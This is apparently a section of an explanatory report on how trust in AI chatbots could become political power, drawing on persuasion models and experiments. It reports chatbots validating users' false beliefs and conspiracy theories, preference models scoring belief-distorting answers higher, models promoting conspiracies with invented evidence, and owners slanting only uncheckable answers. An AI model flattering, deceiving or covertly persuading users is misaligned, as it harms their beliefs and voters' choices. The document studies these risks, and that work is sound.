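*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude. An automated system looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of possible belief distortion occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases of this kind usually arose because Claude validated the user's beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Few of these users checked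 what they read against other evidence.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and a conversation that could distort someone's beliefs hasn't necessarily done so. The flagged conversations were also concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, which people may rate differently anyway. But the finding is consistent with the experiments, and some of the researchers who reported it work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and has no obvious interest in reporting it.

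High ratings can also make the problem worse, because developers use people's preferences in post-training. They often train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would choose, and adjust the chatbot to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to distort a user's beliefs or choices. If users rate agreement above accuracy, a developer who relies on their ratings may make the chatbot more agreeable and less accurate, and gain users' trust by doing so.

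### Where people can learn from experience

Regular users may learn from experience when to trust a chatbot, as they do with other machines. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. Its owner sees the error every time and soon stops believing the display. Similarly, people who ask a chatbot for directions to a station find out within minutes whether the directions were right. A programmer can run a chatbot's code and see whether it works, though a security flaw may stay hidden for years.

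Feedback on advice about money, diet or careers takes longer and is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the chatbot's advice was the reason. Feedback can also come too late to help. A Pennsylvania voter who believed Gemini's wrong deadline for requesting a mail-in ballot would learn of the mistake only after losing the chance to vote by mail. She might trust the chatbot less at the next election, but she would have received feedback on its accuracy only once in the whole campaign.

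On many questions about history and foreign policy, a user never learns from experience whether a chatbot's answer was right. If it says that sanctions shortened a war, nobody can rerun the war without them. She can look up the date of a treaty, but she has to find and trust another source, and nothing in her own life will prompt her to check.

The conversations with Claude roughly illustrate the difference feedback can make. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many regretted it when the other person reacted badly. In about 50 others, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had validated, and most went on believing them. One thanked Claude for opening their eyes. The comparison is only suggestive, because Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if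 the user expressed it in the same conversation.

Experience in one subject can also give people misplaced confidence in another. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbots, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) suggest that users who catch a model's errors in their own field may keep trusting it in fields where they can't check. They compare this to Gell-Mann amnesia, in which people notice a newspaper's errors about their own subject but still believe its other pages. Conversely, a programmer whose chatbot writes working code every day has good evidence about its code, but she may also come to trust its account of a border dispute. Jones and colleagues didn't test for either pattern, since the assistant's record and the final question always concerned the same general kinds of puzzle.

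### How far the results apply to politics

The percentages from these puzzles probably overstate how easily a chatbot could change someone's mind about politics. The assistants shifted people's confidence by as much as 48 percentage points, compared with about 5 to 15 points in typical studies of AI persuasion. The questions had definite answers and covered topics few people feel strongly about, such as the smoothness of a billiard ball. Participants had no financial reason to answer correctly, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately after each conversation. The first three experiments used only psychology students from one American university, and the fourth, which recruited adults online, always gave feedback. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results apply where people hold strong views tied to their identity.

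However, many political questions don't involve such views. A voter may have no idea what a ballot measure would change or who pays a tariff, which puts her in much the same position as a student facing an unfamiliar physics problem. The finding that people need feedback to recognise an unreliable source should also apply to political questions better than the percentages do. A voter who can't find out which of a chatbot's answers were right can't learn how reliable it is, however much she cares about the subject.

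Political opponents and journalists publicly dispute claims, which gives people a kind of feedback that the experiments lacked. But participants in the experiments got the correct answer from the researchers and had little reason to doubt it. If a newspaper contradicts a chatbot's account of a tariff, a voter will correct her view of the chatbot only if she trusts the newspaper more.

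## How trust in a source can turn into power

Many writers on AI and democracy argue that whoever controls a source most people believe can influence how they vote. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) argue this more cautiously in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* They note that chatbots already had more than 100 million monthly users combined, and that if citizens use them to learn about public affairs and elections, even weak biases could significantly change the distribution of political beliefs.

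Some accounts of this power are more dramatic. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), a newspaper column, describes a handful of men whose AI systems "increasingly stand between citizens and reality itself". It contrasts a Roman emperor, who couldn't influence what a merchant in China thought, with Elon Musk, who can influence what 600 million users of X believe. In the *Prospect* article *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, Zuckerman thinks we should worry about AI killing off informed democracy whether or not it might end humanity.

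An audience of 600 million doesn't show how many of those people believe what they read or vote differently because of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections, partly because it is hard to persuade large numbers of voters and to reach the right ones. Reaching voters is less of a problem for a chatbot, because they come to it with questions, but they may not believe its answers. Economists' models of persuasion help identify the conditions under which trust gives a source's owner power, but they can't show how often those conditions hold.

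### What an owner gains from trust

Suppose a voter asks an AI assistant whether a ballot measure would raise her taxes. The measure wouldn't, but she doesn't know that, and she assigns a probability of 0.3 to claim A, that it would. She thinks the assistant is honest with probability *t*. An honest assistant gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, while a captured one always answers A because its owner wants the measure to fail.

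If A were true, she would get the answer A with probability 0.95*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 − 0.05*t*. If A is false, the probability is 0.05*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 − 0.95*t*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her belief in A after that answer should be

0.3(1 − 0.05*t*) / [0.3(1 − 0.05*t*) + 0.7(1 − 0.95*t*)].

At *t* = 0.9 this is 0.2865/0.388, or about 0.74. The table gives the result for three levels of trust, along with her belief after the opposite answer and her trust in the assistant if she later learns that A was false.

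| Trust before asking | Belief in A after the answer A | Belief in A after the answer "not A" | Trust once she learns that A was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The more she trusts the assistant, the further its owner can shift her belief. If she votes against the measure whenever she thinks A is more likely than not, the captured answer changes her vote only if her trust is above about 0.62.

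Distrust protects her vote better than it protects her belief. An honest assistant would probably have answered that the measure wouldn't raise her taxes, and her belief in A would have dropped to 0.02. It would have dropped that far even with trust of only 0.1, because in this model only an honest source gives that answer. The captured answer leaves her belief at 0.32, close to the 0.3 she started with, but the owner has kept it 30 percentage points higher than an unslanted report would have left it. A newspaper she trusts could correct this by printing the facts.

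If she finds out that A was false, her trust in the source falls from 0.9 to 0.045/0.145, or 0.31, because an honest source would have made this mistake 5 percent of the time and a captured one always makes it. If the owner then tries another false claim to which she gives a probability of 0.3, her belief in it rises only to 0.37. If she never finds out that A was false, her trust still falls, but only to 0.74, because a surprising answer is itself a sign of capture. Claims that people already expect to be true reduce trust less. If she had given A a probability of 0.9 at the start, hearing it would have lowered her trust only to 0.89.

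An owner can also avoid exposure by slanting only the answers that users can't check, while the assistant stays accurate about train times and recipes. Leaving out facts is even safer for the owner, since there may be no false statement to find.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar problem, in which a firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest. The country's leader chooses the bank's official reporting rule. With some probability the bank follows that rule, and otherwise it releases whatever message the leader wants. The firm can't tell which has happened. Even when the bank is certain to follow the rule, the leader can gain by choosing one that suits her.

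### How a known rule can steer a rational listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains this with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

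With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants. With a perfect one, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and three-sevenths of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30 people. The judge then sees 60 defendants with incriminating results. Half of them are guilty, so the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60. (The model assumes that she convicts when the odds are even. If she didn't, the prosecutor could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people.)

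The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she still can't do better by ignoring the results. If she acquits everyone, she is right about the 70 innocent defendants. If she follows the results, she is right about 30 of the 60 people she convicts and all 40 she acquits, which also makes 70. The evidence is real, but the prosecutor designed the investigation so that he gets all the benefit.

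The judge's average belief doesn't change. She is 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages to the 30 percent she started with. The prosecutor gains because her decision is all or nothing. He raises her belief from a little below her threshold for conviction to exactly that threshold in as many cases as he can, and she would have acquitted the other defendants anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain this way whenever the listener wouldn't do what he wants by default and a small change in her belief wouldn't change her action. Yes-or-no votes often meet both conditions.

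Suppose an assistant's owner wants ballot measures to pass. Of 100 measures, 30 would benefit the voter. The assistant recommends those 30 and another 30 that wouldn't, and she votes for all 60, even if the owner has published the rule for choosing them. To avoid this, she would have to find a better source or raise her standard. If she voted yes only when she was at least 90 percent sure a measure would benefit her, the owner could get her vote for at most 33, because adding more than 3 bad measures to the 30 good ones would put her below 90 percent.

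The model assumes that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal a result once he has it. An assistant partly fits this assumption, because its training and system prompt exist before the voter asks her question. But the operator can rewrite the system prompt at any time without her knowing. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the paper, applies the model to persuasive AI. One objection there is that in most cases nobody could define all the possible states of the world. That is less of a problem for a yes-or-no question about a ballot measure than for an open-ended conversation.

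### When the speaker can say anything

If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty. The judge, knowing this, would ignore him and convict nobody. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a speaker who can likewise say anything, and who knows more than the listener but has different interests. They find that the speaker can convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

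For example, suppose an adviser knows the best housing budget for a city, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 million dollars, and he always wants the voter to choose 10 million more than that. She can't believe an exact figure, because he would inflate it. He can credibly tell her only whether the best budget is below or above 30 million, and she then picks the middle of the range, 15 or 65 million. If the best budget is exactly 30 million, he wants 40 million, which is 25 million away from both of her choices. If it is lower, he prefers 15 million, and if it is higher, he prefers 65 million, so he has nothing to gain by misreporting.

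The adviser's bias has made the voter's choices much less precise without getting him a larger budget on average, because her choices and the best budgets both average 50 million. If he wanted only 1 million more than the best amount, he could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, but if he wanted at least 25 million more, she would have no reason to believe anything he said about the best amount.

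A known conflict of interest therefore limits what a source can achieve, unless its owner can commit to a rule as the prosecutor does. But if the voter wrongly thinks the adviser wants what she wants, he can add 10 million to the figure, and she will overspend by that amount almost every time. Users of an assistant may make the same mistake, since the students in Jones and colleagues' study could not tell deliberate misleading from honest error.

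### Attention share

These models include only one source, but most voters follow several. Prat's measure of media power, which takes the others into account, compares how people vote with how they would vote after unbiased reporting. It starts with how each voter divides her attention. A voter who follows four sources gives a quarter of it to each and none to any other. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions over all voters.

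In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat gives the example of a country of 20 million people. Half get all their news from one television channel, TV1. The other half watch TV2, but 5 million of them split their time equally between TV2 and a newspaper, and the other 5 million split theirs equally among TV2 and three other sources. Both channels have 10 million viewers, but TV1's attention share is 50 percent and TV2's is 18.75 percent, because TV2 gets half the attention of one quarter of the country and a quarter of the attention of another quarter.

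How heavily people rely on one source can matter more than how many people it reaches. LSE Business Review's *Information inequality makes voters vulnerable to manipulation* (2018) reports that Rupert Murdoch ranked as the most powerful owner of news in the United States because Fox News has many viewers and they use fewer other sources than most people do. Standard measures of competition can fail to detect this kind of power. The US Department of Justice counts an industry as unconcentrated if it scores below 1,500 on the index it uses, and American radio, television stations and daily newspapers scored 545, 253 and 191.

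Prat turns attention share into a measure of power over elections. In the simplest version, each voter remembers one news item, which comes at random from one of her sources, and nobody suspects slant. A captured source with attention share *a* then delivers a share *a* of the votes to the candidate its owner prefers. Suppose the better candidate gets a share *s* of the remaining votes. She ends up with (1 − *a*)*s* and ties when this equals one half. With unslanted reporting she would have won by *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Solving for *s* gives the largest lead that the owner could overturn:

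2*s* − 1 = *a*/(1 − *a*).

A source with a 20 percent share of attention could overturn an electoral lead of 25 percentage points, and one with 50 percent could get any candidate elected. Using American data from 2012, Prat calculated that News Corp could overturn a lead of 22 points, Comcast 15 and Time Warner 12.

These are upper limits, and they depend heavily on how many voters are naive, meaning that they take slanted reports at face value. If a share *m* of voters are naive and the rest are immune, an owner with attention share *a* controls only *m* × *a* of the votes. To match one estimate of Fox News's effect on the 2000 presidential election, Prat had to assume that only 8.5 percent of voters were naive, which left News Corp with about a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election. A different estimate of the channel's influence implies a naive share several times as large.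 But even modest attention shares could matter in a close race. In each of the 36 countries that Kennedy and Prat (2019) studied, at least one organisation had an attention share of 8 percent or more, according to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*. If a quarter of voters were naive, that organisation would control at least 2 percent of the vote.

The size of a source's audience can matter more than how concentrated that audience's attention is. Suppose voters remember nearly everything they read, and compare two captured sources that each have a 40 percent share of attention. If a source has all the attention of 40 percent of voters, its candidate would lose the election, because the other 60 percent would know who the better candidate was. If a source has 40 percent of every voter's attention, it could mislead the whole electorate, as long as the better candidate's true lead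 was below about 67 points.

### A hypothetical assistant

In this example, 40 of every 100 voters use an AI assistant for political information. Half of all voters are naive, and each remembers one item, as in Prat's simplest version. The table shows how much the power of the assistant's owner depends on what else the 40 users read.

| Where the 40 users get political information | Attention share | Votes the owner controls | Largest lead the owner could overturn |
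|---|---|---|---|
| All use the assistant and nine other sources | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| 10 use only the assistant, 30 use it and two others | 20% | 10% | 11 points |
| All use only the assistant | 40% | 20% | 25 points |

The assistant has the same number of users in every row, but its owner controls ten times as many votes in the last row as in the first. Today's chatbots are probably much closer to the first row, because few people use them for news and those who do tend to have other sources.

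An assistant's share of a person's attention can be much larger on particular subjects than it is overall. A voter who reads two newspapers may ask only an assistant about a local judge or the wording of a ballot measure, because neither newspaper has covered it. Prat's measure takes a person's news sources as a whole, so it would understate the power of the assistant's owner over elections that few journalists cover. It would perhaps overstate that power in a presidential race, where voters meet the same claims everywhere.

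The formula also treats a chatbot's answer like any other news item. A voter may give a direct reply to her question more weight than a headline she happened to see, or less if she doubts chatbots. Prat recognises a related problem with older media, where nobody knows whether an hour of newspaper reading informs people more than an hour of television.

### The conditions for power

An owner needs both attention and belief to gain political power. Prat's formula multiplies the two, so an assistant controls no votes if nobody believes it or if nobody consults it about politics. The most trusted source is therefore not necessarily the most powerful. A source that 90 percent of a small audience believes may control fewer votes than one that 30 percent of a huge audience believes.

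For attention to become power, one person or organisation must also control the answers people receive. Prat adds up the attention shares of all the sources one owner controls, so a company that runs a chatbot, a search engine with AI summaries and a phone assistant should count as one source. If several independent companies build their products on the same model, whoever trains it may be able to slant all of them. An owner has less power than its attention share suggests if its engineers refuse to carry out an order or carry it out badly.

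How long the power lasts depends on how soon people learn that answers are slanted. If outsiders catch one slanted answer in 20, an AI's owner can expect to use about 20 before being caught, and news of the first one caught may reach only a few of the people who believed the slanted answers. An owner who cares about a single election may not mind being caught afterwards, but one who wants influence for decades has to be more careful. That owner may gain more influence from small omissions than from a lie that, if caught, could cut users' trust from 0.9 to 0.31.

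Exposing a source's bias does little to weaken its influence if users keep relying on it. Prat's worst case assumes that nobody leaves a source that becomes biased, though he notes that a minority of Italian television viewers did so when Silvio Berlusconi was in power. Leaving is easy for someone who can open a rival chatbot in another tab. It is harder if her assistant holds years of her files and conversations, if her employer chose it, or if the alternatives don't work in her language. She may also keep using it for other things, such as work email, and still glance at its answers about politics.

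The owner of an AI system would have a lot of power over belief if the system had a large share of people's attention, users believed it and found it hard to leave, and the owner had sole control and little risk of exposure. The owner would have almost no power without users' attention or belief, but might still have some without one of the other conditions. For example, an owner who is bound to be exposed next month can still swing a vote this week.

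### Whether competition would prevent it

Competition could remove several of these conditions at once. Prat's essay illustrates this with a politician who wants to hide a scandal. Suppose an outlet would earn 10 million dollars by being the only one to publish the story. Each outlet would then need at least that much to stay silent, so the politician would need at least 20 million dollars to silence two independent owners and 100 million to silence ten.

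Some evidence for this comes from newspapers. In countries where the five largest newspapers have less than 75 percent of the audience, the most senior elected politician stays in office for about five years on average, compared with over ten years where they have more. This is only a correlation, and leaders who stay in power for a long time may also help their allies buy newspapers.

Competition between assistants can work through a single user who consults more than one. Suppose the voter who heard A from a captured assistant also asks a second assistant. She trusts both equally, and their errors and chances of capture are independent. If the second answers "not A", her belief in A falls from 0.74 to 0.13. An honest second assistant thus removes most of the first owner's influence on her, and if enough voters compare answers, a slanted assistant should lose customers.

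However, this helps only people who ask a second assistant, and a rival can attract users by agreeing with them instead of being more accurate. Rivals may also share a slant, in which case the second assistant answers A too. The voter should then stay at 0.74, but if she mistakes the two answers for independent evidence, her belief in A, which is false, rises to 0.95.

Rival companies could end up with the same slant because they train their models on much of the same web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, which collected 118 million articles from state media, found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of all web data in Uyghur. A new company that wanted to offer an honest assistant in Uyghur would have to filter out or replace that text. Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreigners. Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly,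 while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine, so a model could learn Russian accounts of many subjects on which Ukrainian outlets published little.

Evidence that rival models lean the same way politically is weaker. Summerfield and colleagues noted reports that models given certain kinds of post-training tended to choose libertarian and progressive answers, such as support for deregulation and civil rights. But those tests made the models choose from a fixed list, and models such as ChatGPT usually gave balanced replies to open questions. Rival models can also differ on American politics, as OpenAI's and Google's did in Schaul's test. Journalists and customers watch that subject, though, and the models may still share a slant on subjects that get less scrutiny.

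A slant that all the assistants share doesn't necessarily give any of the companies power. If it came from the training text by accident, there may be nobody who can control it. But anyone who can change the text the assistants share, such as a government that floods the web with its own articles, can influence all of them at once without owning any. In Prat's simplest model, an assistant with a 5 percent share of attention could overturn a lead of about 5 points. Someone who could slant four such assistants would have a 20 percent share and could overturn a lead of 25 points.

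Opposite slants are less dangerous for elections. Prat points out that adding a right-wing source to a country with mostly left-leaning ones may even leave voters better off. If two assistants had equal shares and opposite slants, their effects on the vote count could cancel out. But if each voter used only the assistant that shared her politics, both groups would still hold false beliefs that an unslanted report would have corrected.

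Competition between owners also offers little protection against a government that can pressure them all. Prat concedes that even the strictest limits on ownership can't stop a sufficiently powerful autocrat from capturing the media. If a country had ten competing assistants and the law made them all give the same answer about the president, the government would have their combined attention share on that question.

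## How far a conversation with an AI moves political beliefs

The power of whoever controls an AI system's answers depends partly on how far those answers can change people's minds. Researchers usually test this by asking people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then randomly assigning them to two groups. One group has a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. The control group either has no conversation or chats with an AI about something other than politics. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings. If the first group averages 61 and the control group averages 52, the model has moved opinion by 9 percentage points. The control group lets researchers separate the model's effect from that of the day's news or of answering the same question twice.

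A 9-point shift is a change in the average rating, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If 100 voters all rate a rent-control measure at 45 out of 100 and move to 54, they all go from leaning against it to leaning in favour. If they all start at 20 and move to 29, they all still oppose it. The average would also rise by 9 points if 10 voters moved up by 90 points and the rest didn't move.

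These experiments don't measure power over belief directly, because the control group gets no information on the issue rather than an unslanted report. If a model moves a voter 9 points towards rent control and a fair summary would have done the same, nobody has exercised power over her belief. But if a fair summary would have moved her 5 points the other way, the slanted conversation has left her 14 points from where the summary would have.

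### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments on whether talking with an AI changes people's political views. The experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's views by about 9 points.

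Post-training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 percent. The most successful method used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help.

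A company's ordinary post-training can make more difference to a model's persuasiveness than a large increase in computing power. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two are probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the user never added more than one point.

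The choice of prompt changed the model's persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. Instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was instructed only to be as persuasive as it could. It also worked better than instructing the model to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

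The more persuasive methods also tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, about 81 percent of claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points. Models in those conditions made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate. The average model made about 6, and 16 percent were inaccurate.

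The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. A researcher quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests instead that anyone who needs enough facts will eventually run out of good ones. An owner who asks an AI for a lot of evidence to persuade people might therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

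The evidence is less clear on whether conversation makes a model more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages about controversial issues in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

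### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

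| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the debaters moved people by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

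When the researchers cut the AI's replies to about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write rather than from better arguments. The experiment's rules added to that advantage, since the humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with ready-made answers might do better than the debaters.

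People were almost unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. People who heard inaccurate claims were as likely as others to feel that they had learned a lot. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy and gets ten paragraphs in reply faces a similar problem, because she can't check 37 claims during the conversation.

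The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

### Candidates

Voters tend to have firmer views about presidential candidates than about individual policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change voters' views of candidates in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The researchers ran similar experiments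 during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

Likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. A researcher quoted by Scientific American described the overall shift as a couple of percentage points and "not a huge effect". Both descriptions are fair because advertisements move people very little. A shift of this size could change the vote of an undecided person who moves from 48 to 52 on Harris, but not that of a committed Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9.

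Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. Political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. One side's voters could therefore get less accurate information even if both campaigns give their chatbots the same instructions.

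### Conspiracy theories

In a 2024 study, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell, and follow-up surveys showed that the change had lasted two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to theories that are still developing.

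The 2024 result did not show whether the chatbots succeeded because they were right. If people recognise good evidence, it should be harder for a chatbot to talk them into a false theory than out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100.

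| Model | After it argued for the theory | After it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with orders to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

(The experiments had no control group without a conversation on the theory, because earlier work had found that belief hardly changes in such a group.)

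On average, models raised belief in these theories about as well as they lowered it. One participant thought there was a 49 percent chance that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, she raised that to 99 percent. However, arguments against a theory more often produced very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while only 7 percent moved that far towards one.

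Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to refute them almost unchanged. The drop occurred partly because the model stopped complying in 15 percent of these conversations, often because giving accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. When it did comply, it kept more than half of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues point out that true statements can mislead if a model leaves out context or puts suggestive facts side by side. A fact-checker reviewing such a conversation claim by claim might find no errors.

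Developers can also build models to refuse. When researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, it mostly argued against them instead, so belief in the theories fell by 14 points among people who were meant to hear the case for them. Such a refusal protects users from outsiders who write malicious prompts, but not from the developer, who can remove it in post-training.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, both for and against a theory, as the models of persuasion predict, though frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. The misleading conversations didn't damage trust in AI. In the first experiment, trust rose more after the model had promoted a theory than after it had refuted one, and people rated its arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against one.

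The researchers reversed the effect by telling participants that the model had misled them and rebutting its false claims in a second AI conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from people who knew exactly which claims were false. A voter with a captured assistant would have to get the correction from someone else, possibly after the election.

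People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After it argued in favour, the share rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This caution should slow the spread of false theories online, but it helps less in elections, because votes are secret.

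### When people use chatbots to look things up

All these models had instructions to persuade, but most people who ask a chatbot about politics just want to know something. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes trials for the AI Security Institute that came closer to this situation. In the first, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again.

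Researching a topic made people more likely to believe the true statements about it and less likely to believe the false ones, and the improvement was almost identical for chatbots and search engines. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. With both tools, people moved somewhat towards progressive views on the topics they had researched, so someone who tested only chatbots might have thought the shift was specific to them.

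In a second trial with 1,711 people, researchers instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither prompt changed the result. The researchers chose at random which view the persuasive model should support, so if it pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, the two effects could cancel out in the average. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments. The trial therefore gives little reassurance that an AI's owner couldn't change beliefs by pushing everybody in one direction.

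The finding about unprompted chatbots is sounder, but the models were less capable than today's and, unlike most current chatbots, generally couldn't search the web. None had a reputation for strong political bias. AISI still concludes that concern about chatbots' impact on elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". That is reasonable if the concern is about unintentional errors, because a chatbot can get many details wrong, as the audits show, and still leave its users knowing more than before.

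Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 people just after the British general election of July 2024. Thirty-two percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot for information relevant to their electoral choice. Asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 9 percent named chatbots and 54 percent named television. Among those who had used chatbots for politics, 87 percent found them accurate. Forty percent reported that chatbots had some influence on their voting intentions, mostly by encouraging them to vote.

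### Whether the effects would reach an election

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the sceptical case in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Americans spent more than 15 billion dollars on the 2024 election cycle, yet a review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. In another study, more than 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with only a small effect on turnout. Simon and Altay explain that voters already have party loyalties, often from early in life, and adjust their views only slightly when they learn something new. Fact-checks, for example, correct false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate.

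They also cite a review of experiments with more than 194,000 people, who were good at telling false news from true and doubted true stories more than they believed false ones. That finding doesn't carry over well to chatbots, because people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones when a single conversation contained dozens of them.

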